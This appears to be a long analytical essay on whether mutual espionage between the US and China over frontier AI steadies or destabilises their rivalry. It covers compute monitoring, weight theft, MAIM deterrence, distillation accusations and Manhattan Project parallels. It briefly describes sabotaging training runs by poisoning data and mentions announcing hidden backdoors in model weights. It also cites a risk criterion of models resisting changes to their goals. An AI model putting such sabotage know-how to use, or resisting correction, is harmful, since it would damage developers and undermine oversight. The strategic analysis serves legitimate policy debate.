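# Mutual espionage as informal transparency between rival AI powers

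## What one AI power can learn by spying on another

Mutual espionage between AI powers means that the United States and China, and the companies that build their strongest AI systems, spy on each other's AI work. Observers widely believe that both sides do this, though neither government publishes what it collects. Some strategists think spying lets each side follow the other's progress, which lowers the risk of surprise, panic and preventive attack without a treaty. Others think it helps the spying side gain capabilities, narrows the leader's advantage and feeds suspicion.

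Suppose that an intelligence service gains lasting access to the internal messages of a rival country's leading AI laboratory. It learns that a new model has finished training, that the model did worse than the team had hoped on the company's own tests, and that the next attempt must wait for more chips. Its government may relax, since the rival is not about to pull ahead and the case for sabotage is weak. But the same archive may also describe how the laboratory trained the model, and a service that finds this information is unlikely to leave it there. If the laboratory then discovers the intrusion, its own government has to guess whether the spies were monitoring its progress or stealing its technology. Whether the access makes a clash between the two countries more or less likely depends largely on what the service can learn this way that it could not learn from outside, which in turn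 depends on how companies build these systems.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. It is made with three inputs: compute (specialised chips and the time they run), data (mostly text, code and images) and algorithms (the procedures that turn compute and data into a working system). The model starts as a very large file of more or less random numbers. During the training run, the chips process trillions of words of text, repeatedly comparing the model's prediction of the next word with the actual one and adjusting all the numbers slightly to make the actual word more likely. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

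Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, reports that the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. After the main run comes post-training, a set of further and usually cheaper training rounds that make the raw model more useful. One important technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the training procedure makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred.

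Algorithms deserve attention because better ones have substituted for a great many chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term for everything from a model's basic design to methods for cleaning data, post-training techniques and ways to run a finished model faster. It cites an estimate that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

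### What outsiders can see

The data centres that house AI chips are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of them. According to its *Methodology*, its analysts begin with news reports and company announcements, then search satellite images for a combination of features that a warehouse lacks: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the site can shed, and so how much power its computers draw. From the power, and from what they know about who bought which chips and when, they estimate how many chips the site holds. They check their estimates against building permits and company statements. For one building at the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled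 on 147.

The same approach works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has a capacity equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI processors, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The site is about 7 per cent of the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks as the largest in the world. Each H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at its theoretical peak the Horinger site would perform 10²⁶ operations in about a week. Real runs fall well short of the peak, so several weeks is more realistic. Even so, if engineers could get the chips to work together on a single run, the site could train a model on the scale of the largest of 2025, though satellite images don't show whether anyone has used it for that.

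Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses its computing power, or in what shares, because AI companies rent much of their compute from other firms on terms that often stay secret. Its database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79, and most of the sites in it are in the United States. Small sites escape notice, and permits are harder to find in some countries than in others. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count China's chips, also argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a scheme for identifying customers. ChinaTalk hopes that Washington secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own.

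Companies also publish a good deal about themselves. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of compute. It noted that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Although DeepSeek had stated nothing false, a reader who took the first figure for the cost of the whole effort would have badly underestimated what a rival would have to spend to catch up.

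Outsiders can learn more from released models, because anyone can question them. A competitor can sometimes infer part of a model's design from its test scores, its answers and how long it takes to respond. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, and once these appeared, other developers could notice the idea and reconstruct it. But a subtle change to the training procedure may leave no outward sign.

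By the estimates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collect, the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have added roughly another factor of three. An outside analyst can see the growth in compute in new buildings and cooling towers, but not the gain from algorithms. Ignoring that gain for two years would mean underrating what a given data centre can do by a factor of eight or nine. Post-training probably widens the gap. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, another account of the international assessment, improvements in capability increasingly come from that stage, which has typically cost far less than the main training run and so gives a satellite analyst less to look at.

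### What only insiders know

Some of the facts that matter most to a rival government are known only inside the AI company. A company may finish a model weeks or months before the public hears of it. Its staff know how the model did on internal tests, including tests of dangerous abilities, when the next training run starts and what it is for, and how much of the company's research its own AI systems now do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research autonomously and build their own successors. They think it could move fast enough to leave every rival behind. Its early stages could run on chips already in place, so the site would look much the same in satellite images.

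In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, talks in unusually specific terms about his company's computing infrastructure, how it trains and deploys its models, and Huawei's AI hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compares his claims with technical papers, supply-chain data and public disclosures. An intelligence service would have to check inside information in the same way, since people inside a company can be mistaken about their own position or make it sound better than it is.

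Intelligence services get such material by penetration, which is standing secret access to a rival's organisation through recruited people or compromised computers. A recruited insider understands what the documents mean. She can report what the research director said over lunch, judge which of the announced plans anyone takes seriously, and answer follow-up questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty security and AI specialists, who rated human intelligence threats, along with weaknesses in a company's personnel and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. This is expert judgement rather than a count of cases, but it makes sense because some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in the workshop remarked that somebody could give away the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on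 which today's language models rest, while chatting at a party. But an insider sees only her own part of the project, especially where the company deliberately divides knowledge between teams, and she has her own reasons for what she passes on.

Computer intrusion yields a large volume of material in its exact wording. Someone who can read a company's message system sees months of dated messages that engineers wrote without outsiders in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy to achieve and write that a single undisclosed flaw in a messaging application or a phone would be enough at most companies, though this is an assertion, not a finding. Intruders miss whatever nobody writes down, and they need someone who can tell which of many thousands of messages matter. Computer intrusion is nearly indispensable for obtaining model weights, because a person can remember an idea but cannot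 memorise a file of that size, although she may help somebody copy it.

The history of the atomic bomb gives some idea of how much human spies can steal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Simple, abstract ideas, such as the principle of a bomb design, were the easiest to pass on, but with that much material the spies could also pass on concrete engineering, such as how to separate uranium isotopes. Tacit knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which problems are worth a year's work, is harder to steal because its owner cannot fully put it into words. A spy can do little with it without bringing the person over or finding a way to write the skill down.

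### Progress, method and weights

Either channel can reveal three kinds of information, and any case for or against mutual spying has to distinguish them. Progress information is what a rival has achieved, is training or plans, without the knowledge needed to copy it. An example is a message reporting that an unreleased model has passed the company's test for a week of unaided programming. Method information is the algorithms, training recipes, data and engineering practice behind the rival's progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. An adversary who obtained the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on, provided it had the necessary chips, data and engineers. Weights are the trained model itself. A thief who copies them can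 run the model at once without doing any research, but has to steal again to get the next version.

The distinction between progress and method comes partly from an exchange in the comments on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. A critic asked how any project could know it was ahead if secrecy were tight and spying ineffective. It would have to assume that its rival was at least level, and would then put as little into safety as it could get away with. The reply was that a project can keep its achievements secret, or its techniques, or both, as the Manhattan Project did. In an AI race, the techniques might stay secret while everybody knew which projects existed and roughly how good they were. Rivals could then judge the size of a lead without spies, and espionage would only shorten the lead and sour relations. The critic then asked how to arrange honest and credible disclosure. This is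 a strong challenge, because outsiders can establish far more for themselves about chips and buildings than about unreleased models, and for the rest they rely on what companies choose to announce.

These kinds of information also overlap. Ted Hall, a young physicist who offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1944, wanted Moscow to have information about progress, saying it ought to "stay abreast of the progress of experiments and construction". He also passed on methods of separating uranium. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, and American officials disagreed about the harm this had done. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, cared about the most advanced technical secrets. His opponents thought the general outlines alone would save a competitor time, and the historian Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage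 and AI Governance* cites, judges that they had the stronger case. Learning that a route works reveals something about method. Weights can reveal method too, since whoever holds them can work out some of the techniques used to make them.

Strategists nevertheless treat stealing a model's weights as a more serious act than spying on its developer. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Their ladder of hostile acts puts spying on a developer's communications, devices and premises on the lowest rung, and theft of weights one rung up, beside covert sabotage.

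### When spying amounts to transparency

Spying alone does not create an informal transparency regime, in which rivals see into each other's projects through espionage and tolerate it without a treaty. Both sides must have access, and that access must give them an accurate picture. Each side must also know that the other is watching and tolerate it, neither retaliating nor sealing off its project.

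The conditions can fail separately, as the atomic case shows. Soviet intelligence was accurate on what mattered most. Two spies independently delivered the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Moscow that American counterintelligence had not planted a false one. But the United States had no comparable access to the Soviet project. The Americans also did not know how closely Moscow was following their work. When Groves and his opponents quarrelled over the Smyth Report, neither side knew the extent of the spying, and investigators identified the physicist Klaus Fuchs, one of the two most important spies, only in 1949. Tolerance failed as well. The discovery in 1946 that another physicist, Alan Nunn May, had spied for Moscow may have reduced the chance that the powers would hand control of nuclear weapons to international institutions.

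Two AI powers could meet most of the conditions and still misjudge each other. Each might have sources in the other's laboratories, know that the other did too, and raise no objection, while those sources worked in the wrong team and reported in good faith that little was happening. Governments may also tolerate only the spying they expect. A participant in the same comment thread under *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* observed that governments assume they are being watched most of the time and hardly react to spies they have already allowed for, but that an unsuspected spy in a very sensitive post probably does a lot of damage to relations.

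The conditions are also in tension. Hendrycks and colleagues think a standoff can be stable without lengthy treaty negotiations, so long as states collectively recognise their situation. Yet a laboratory that knows it is being watched has a reason to shut the spies out or plant false reports for them.

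## The case that mutual spying steadies the rivalry

People who think mutual spying steadies the rivalry give two reasons. The deterrence argument is that spying lets each side see the other's project well enough to threaten it with sabotage, so neither dares to make a bid for dominance. The lost-prize argument is that spying lets the slower side steal whatever the faster side builds, so being first is worth little and nobody needs to hurry. People rarely separate these arguments, perhaps because both predict a calmer race, but the first requires spies to gather information about the rival's project, while the second requires them to steal the model itself.

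### Deterrence through visibility

Hendrycks and colleagues make the fullest version of the deterrence argument in their case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They start from a standard premise of international relations theory, that no authority stands above states, so each looks after its own survival and watches how its power compares with its rivals'. They add that a country that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could speed up every kind of weapons research at once. That country might gain only what they call subnuclear dominance, in which it could wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberattack, or outfight it with new drones, while nuclear deterrence still held. Or it might gain a strategic monopoly. If AI could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or design a missile shield that worked, the rival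 could no longer answer a nuclear attack and would have to accept the winner's terms.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no power would wait passively for this. If the leading state lost control of its AI, everyone's survival would be at stake, and if it kept control, its rivals' survival would be. There might also be little time to decide, since even if an intelligence recursion sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit a decade of development into a year. They point out that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so these cases are better evidence that frightened people consider preventive attacks than that governments carry them out.

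Before a government can sabotage a rival's AI project, its intelligence service has to find out what the rival is building, where it is training the model and who keeps the system running. The rival knows it is exposed, and has to assume that others will sabotage a bid for monopoly before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff arises by default, because spying and sabotage are fairly easy. They expect it to discourage bids for monopoly, delay superintelligence and prevent many of the scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

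The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff, but the two work differently. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state stops a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compare this with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They conclude that the threat can work even if the developer never learns who attacked, since it loses the training run either way.

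### The ladder of hostile acts

A threat of this kind could easily set off the war it is meant to prevent if one side mistook a mild act for a grave one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want the AI powers to make clear to each other how they rank hostile acts. Their example is a ladder of five rungs, with a threshold between each rung and the next.

Espionage is the lowest rung of the ladder. The next rung crosses into covert sabotage and includes stealing the model's weights, secretly degrading a training run, and causing the developer's chips to fail more often. A saboteur might slip bad examples into the training data, tamper with how training adjusts the weights, or break the software that works around faulty chips. Results vary from one training run to the next and are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so developers may blame a disappointing model on bad luck. Hendrycks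 and colleagues compare such sabotage with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant.

On the third rung the sabotage is overt. Hackers attack data centres or the power plants that supply them, or delete the developer's code. On the fourth, missiles or bombs hit the data centres or power plants. Hendrycks and colleagues think such physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because a state can do so much damage by quieter means. At the top are large-scale attacks on many data centres, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues would like countries to build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that attacks on them don't kill civilians.

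This ladder ranks weight theft with sabotage, even though copying a file breaks nothing and the developer can go on using its model. The ranking makes sense if the concern is the balance of power, because a stolen model gives the thief new capabilities, not just the information he would get from reading messages. The line between reading messages and stealing weights is harder to draw in a breached network than in theory, because an intruder who reads the engineers' messages may be only a few steps away from the training system.

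### Why they would not lock the spies out

If visibility keeps the peace, a laboratory that shuts out foreign intelligence services may make the world less safe. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this conclusion. They think it is implausible that information security could keep out a superpower, mostly for practical reasons. Closing every avenue of espionage could take years of extreme effort. At most American AI companies, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and many of their colleagues would also struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would drive talent abroad, and the company would then have to move everyone else to an isolated site.

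Hardening the buildings would be no easier. By their estimate, an underground data centre can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would push a project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach it, and rivals would have several extra years to sabotage the construction.

In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks called the United States "basically an open book" on AI. He thought China had little need to spy more than it did, and that the United States should get better at spying on foreign programmes. This weakens the claim that the standoff already exists, because deterrence through visibility is mutual only if both sides can see, and on Hendrycks's own account one side sees far more than the other. He also said he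 was describing where the world might be later, and did not claim that Chinese officials were already talking in these terms.

The other reason to leave AI projects open to spying is that closing them off would raise the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues only assert this when they discuss information security, but their remarks on missile defence supply the reasoning. In the Cold War, a country that could stop incoming missiles could also strike first without fear of retaliation, so its defences looked to the other side like preparation for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to stay vulnerable. Similarly, if one country moved its AI researchers into a closed compound and started burying its data centres, its rival would lose sight of the project just when it had most reason to suspect a bid for monopoly. Hendrycks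 and colleagues think that rumours alone could cause alarm. They would like formal understandings that neither side will fortify its projects in this way.

They still recommend that laboratories have security strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists, and insiders who would publish a model's weights because they believe technology should be free. The recommended measures range from multi-factor login to closing the blinds during internal presentations. They leave out only the last and most expensive step, which would also stop Beijing or Washington.

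Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, disputes part of this. He uses "security doomer" half in jest for people who think that developers cannot protect AI systems from capable states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. He agrees that security clearances for everyone would be unworkable, and he suspects that protecting most algorithmic ideas would be too burdensome because they spread so easily by word of mouth. But he thinks weights are easier to protect. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fill a few terabytes, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, since even the company's own researchers can query the model without holding a copy. A company could therefore limit how much data leaves a data centre and require several people to approve any transfer of the weights. Brundage concedes that this is far from trivial, and that the necessary hardware features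 do not yet work on models as large as those companies sell, but he has seen no argument that it is impossible. If he is right, making weights "superpower-proof" is much easier than doing the same for ideas and messages, and the case against attempting it is much weaker.

### What spying cannot do alone

Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to rest eventually on inspections as well as spying. They write that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they "need not rely on espionage alone" when they judge whether an attack is justified. One purpose of inspections is to protect ordinary commercial data centres. From a distance, a data centre that answers questions for office workers may look much like one that is training a dangerous successor, and a government that cannot tell them apart might sabotage both. Their model is the Open Skies Treaty,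 under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They hope that AI systems could one day carry out inspections without revealing secrets. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and think it gives states a strong reason to agree on something better.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the same position and draw a sharper contrast. They say rival projects stay "visible and vulnerable to each other" under MAIM, and they expect the alternative, an opaque and heavily hardened race, to bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. Critics warn that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their reply is fair up to a point, but it makes their case depend on how much spies can learn.

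Another objection, from David Abecassis, is that an intelligence recursion might finish in days or weeks, in which case spies' reports would arrive too late to act on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that states could settle on an earlier tripwire if it turned out to be shorter. Other critics doubt that governments have the foresight to threaten sabotage at all. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI work, and cyber commands need little reason to prepare attacks on data centres, since this is their job even when the stakes are low. That makes the spying very likely, but it is weaker evidence that political leaders would turn the results into a measured threat that the other side understood.

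The hardest objection for proponents of this case is that sabotage may not hurt enough to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, and Abecassis separately, point out that a government whose project is sabotaged loses no more than it would by giving the project up, so it may as well try. Let V be what a government expects to gain from a successful bid for dominance, C what it would lose by failing, compared with never having tried, and p the chance that a rival discovers the project and disables it in time. The bid is worth making as long as (1 − p)V is greater than pC, or p is below V/(V + C). If C is a tenth of V, the rival needs about a 91 per cent chance of stopping the project to deter the bid. If C is half of V, it needs about 67 per cent.

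Seen this way, spying deters by raising p, and Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to the objection is mostly about raising C. They want rivals to escalate in steps, so that a government which carries on has to spend research money on defences. If it rejects every demand for talks and openness, it also reveals its intentions, and others can then justify escalating further. Rivals can also reserve their worst threats for the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, and so push a determined government towards safer ones even if it never gives up. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that any state would persist against such a response whatever the consequences. But the prize they describe is total geopolitical power, so deterrence requires a very high p unless failure is ruinous.

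### When theft removes the prize

Peter Jordan's short forum post *Hot Take* makes the lost-prize argument, which involves no threats, by comparing two imaginary worlds. In one, anybody can easily steal any model as soon as its developer has trained it. Training a model then brings neither profit nor military advantage, so hardly anyone will pay for it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would arrive only if some rich group thought it good for everyone and funded it as philanthropy. In the other world, nobody can steal a model. The first company or country to reach AGI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have an enormous incentive to invest and race.

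The real world lies somewhere between the two. Jordan thinks that state services could almost certainly steal models from any of the three leading developers, that organised criminals and rival companies possibly could, and that most private individuals could not. Each improvement in security shortens the list of possible thieves, so the developer can expect to share its gains with fewer competitors and has more reason to invest and race. The usual advice to improve laboratory security step by step may therefore speed up the race a little each time.

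*increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, another forum post, adds that if the loser can soon steal the winning model, the loser's period of danger is brief, as is the winner's advantage. Suppose a government rates sole possession of AGI at +100, a rival's sole possession at −100, and both having it at 0. The difference between winning and losing is 200 points. If quick theft shrinks both the gain and the loss to a tenth, the difference falls to 20, and the government has far less reason to cut corners or consider a preventive attack. The post presents higher stakes as one plausible effect of better security, and doesn't claim that better security is harmful on balance.

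Defenders of deterrence use some of the same reasoning, which helps explain why the two arguments get mixed up. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. On this view, the chance to steal models can itself reduce the risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise advise superpowers not to try to be the only state with capable AI, and to compete in making chips and drones instead.

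Ted Hall, a young physicist who spied for Moscow inside the Manhattan Project, justified himself in much this way. According to notes from the Soviet intelligence archives quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, he said in 1944 that since nobody could take the bomb away from other countries, the Soviet Union ought to know about it, so that it would not come to a peace conference as "a power subjected to blackmail". He gave a similar defence half a century later, after the American government had published the decrypted cables that exposed him. He suggested that if only one country had had the bomb, somebody might have dropped it on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. Instead, he said, the world had come through "a very perilous period of imbalance" into the slightly less perilous phase of mutual assured destruction.

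Hall called such talk purely hypothetical, and nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. He was also not simply seeking a balance of power, since he told the Soviets that theirs was the only country that could be trusted with such a weapon. The Korean War is evidence on the other side. Stalin refused in 1948 to back a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared that the Americans would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that his own bomb would keep them out. If espionage gave him that bomb sooner, it may have helped to start the Korean War as well as to prevent a different war.

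### Three tests of the lost-prize argument

Jordan raises the first difficulty himself. If his reasoning were right, nobody should invest heavily in AGI while security is this weak, because several governments would steal the result at once. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated aim of building it. He admits this confuses him and finds it just as mysterious that people pay for open-source models, which their developers give away.

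Investors can keep funding AI companies despite theft by foreign states, because it hardly touches the revenue they are paying for. Film studios likewise spend hundreds of millions of dollars on files that anyone can copy, because the law keeps enough customers paying. An intelligence service that stole an American model could not openly sell access to it in New York, and Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* assumes that only countries already in the race for AGI would buy it. The company keeps its customers, staff and chips, and will probably have a better model within the year. Theft does shrink the strategic advantage that governments seek, so it might make a government less keen to pay for a crash programme of its own. But it does little to slow a race that private investors fund for profit.

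The leader may keep its strategic advantage even after a theft. Suppose that both sides hold the same model, that the leader needs four months to train its successor, and that the thief has a fifth as many chips. With the same method, the thief would need twenty months to train that successor, and by then the leader could have trained four more models beyond it. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest a simple way to make a stolen model less useful. A company can announce that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, which are secret weaknesses it could later exploit. Whether or not the announcement is true, a foreign army would hesitate to rely on the model.

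A second difficulty is misuse by third parties, which Jordan says he left out for brevity. He grants that anyone who worries mainly about misuse has a much stronger case for security. Once someone publishes the weights of a model that can help to make biological weapons, nobody can recall them, and Hendrycks and colleagues think this may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. A terrorist group would need only a few correct answers from a model stripped of its safeguards, not the latest model or a large data centre. Jordan suggests that where theft is obviously easy, companies may foresee the misuse and decide not to create the dangerous capability. But companies that spend billions despite the risk of theft seem unlikely to stop because of the risk of misuse.

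States may be more careful than other thieves with the models they steal. Banerjee thinks a government would be unlikely to publish a stolen model, partly because it would face diplomatic consequences once the world knew where the model came from. The danger then lies more in poor storage than in deliberate release. Every theft creates another copy, held by an organisation whose security the original developer cannot inspect, and gives third parties another place to steal the model from.

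According to *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most AI laboratories are at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, whereas keeping out a determined top-tier state takes level 5, which could require five years of research and a great deal of money. Only a few governments have intelligence services good enough to exploit that whole gap. If only they stole the models, two or three powers would share the prize and everyone else would go without, unlike in Jordan's world without a prize, where everybody has the model and nobody gains by it. Sharing the prize might calm relations between Washington and Beijing, but a third country would face two states with superintelligence instead of one, and American companies would race one another as hard as before.

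### News or the model itself

The two arguments depend on nearly opposite kinds of spying. For deterrence, a government needs to know that the rival has begun a run, what the run is for, how near it is to a recursion, and enough about the site to make a threat of sabotage believable. It doesn't need a copy of the rival's model. Stealing one would even undermine deterrence, since theft crosses the ladder's first threshold and gives the victim a reason to seal the laboratory. Banerjee notes that developers might tighten security so much after a theft that the thief would get only one chance, and a service that used its access to steal the weights could lose its view of everything that came afterwards.

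The lost-prize argument, by contrast, depends on the transfer of the capability itself, because only that makes winning worth less. News of a rival's success doesn't shrink the rival's advantage, and may well frighten the government that receives it into spending more. There is some overlap between learning about a capability and acquiring it, because a service that holds the weights can test the model and learn how good it is with more certainty than any intercepted message could provide. But those tests cover only a model that already exists, and deterrence depends mostly on the next one.

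The deterrence argument and the lost-prize argument conflict when a company decides what to protect. Suppose Brundage is right that a company can lock up its weights while ideas and gossip go on leaking. Rivals would still hear about progress and could still threaten sabotage, so the deterrence argument would be almost unaffected, but the lost-prize argument would mostly fail, except where the leaked ideas were enough to rebuild the model. *ai 2040 transparency plan* proposes a similar combination by agreement, in which the American and Chinese governments would see how each other's computing power is being used while the weights stayed secure even against nation states. The plan's reason for securing the weights is that a leak would greatly accelerate covert projects and make misuse more likely. By Jordan's reasoning, however, the locked weights would be a prize worth racing for.

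Hall's case illustrates the same difference. He later claimed that he had meant only to tell the Soviet Union that the Americans were building a bomb, although the notes from 1944 and the technical material he handed over are evidence against this. If he had done only that, Moscow would have known what was coming but would have been just as open to blackmail until its own scientists had built a bomb.

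## The case that mutual spying makes the rivalry more dangerous

Most opponents of mutual spying accept the fact behind the lost-prize argument, that theft can let the slower side catch up, but they think this makes the world more dangerous. Some worry about losing the American lead, some about losing the time that a lead gives its holder to make AI safe, and some about how a government will react when it finds a rival's spies in its laboratories. People often raise these worries together, but each rests on its own premises, so a good answer to one may not address the others.

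### Losing the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early and widely cited version of the first objection in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs" he argues that superintelligence will decide military competition between states, that American companies are ahead in building it, and that their lead consists of information, which anyone can copy. That information consists of model weights and of methods, which he calls algorithmic secrets. He concludes that if the Chinese government can steal either, the money and talent that the United States puts into AI will not matter.

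Aschenbrenner thinks the algorithms need protection first. He too assumes that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, so two years of progress are worth about ten times the compute, and four years about a hundred times. He estimates that American controls on chip exports perhaps triple the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, so a leak of one year's algorithmic progress would cancel their effect. Weights become the greater worry once a model can do AI research by itself. He most fears that China will steal such a model just before an intelligence recursion. Even a country that had been far behind could then run copies of the stolen model as researchers, and the two powers would go through the recursion at the same time.

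Aschenbrenner's historical example is the physicist Enrico Fermi's 1940 measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, which bore on whether graphite could help to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard wanted the result kept secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong, and the German project turned to heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. A German spy in Fermi's laboratory could have sent home the correct figure in one message.

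Aschenbrenner grants that serious security would slow the laboratories. A company that slowed by a tenth would lose ground to less careful competitors, so each has reason to wait for the others. But he argues that the country would do better at 90 per cent of its present pace if it kept its results to itself than at full speed if China got them at once. He wants data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers working in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, and constant monitoring of staff, and he thinks companies could manage this only with the government's help. He is more hopeful than Brundage about protecting ideas. He says that perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a particular breakthrough, and that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

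Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and the public record doesn't show whether he was right. Chinese developers have stayed close behind, but it is seldom possible to tell from a finished model whether its makers stole an idea or worked it out themselves.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, reached a similar conclusion a year later in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that the law should require developers to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold favours disclosure but says it does nothing to keep out foreign intelligence services. He argues that China might therefore reach superintelligence first through theft, sabotage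 or both, and gain a monopoly on global power. He relies on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to model weights and architectures. The report also described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. Gladstone's staff had unusual access to the laboratories, but their judgement falls short of a documented theft.

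Arnold proposes stricter rules for riskier models. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate ones would have to publish safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy for their weights and for new algorithms and architectures. For the riskiest models, he wants government-audited data centres, vetted and cleared staff, and a classification system that treats both the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. Models would enter this top tier based on their capabilities, such as making strategic plans or resisting attempts to change their goals. He presents the cost as a joint investment, with federal money strengthening the leading laboratories.

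American officials made related claims in 2026, though mostly about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, using accounts rather than spies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. In September three federal agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) quotes Nick Andersen, the acting director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, as saying such campaigns "threaten to close the gap". In November a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's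 apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

Anthropic alleges that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the US agencies' accusations, and the foreign ministry credited China's progress to the country's own science.

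These statements support the claim that copying narrows the gap, but they provide little evidence about penetration. Guards and staff vetting would not stop a customer who asks a public model millions of questions. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios also conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities.

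Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to five American companies that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click if it stole an advanced model's weights, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation. He asked them to list every known attempt at such theft. According to the same report, few cases of stolen weights are known, so his claim is a forecast that nobody has yet been able to test in public.

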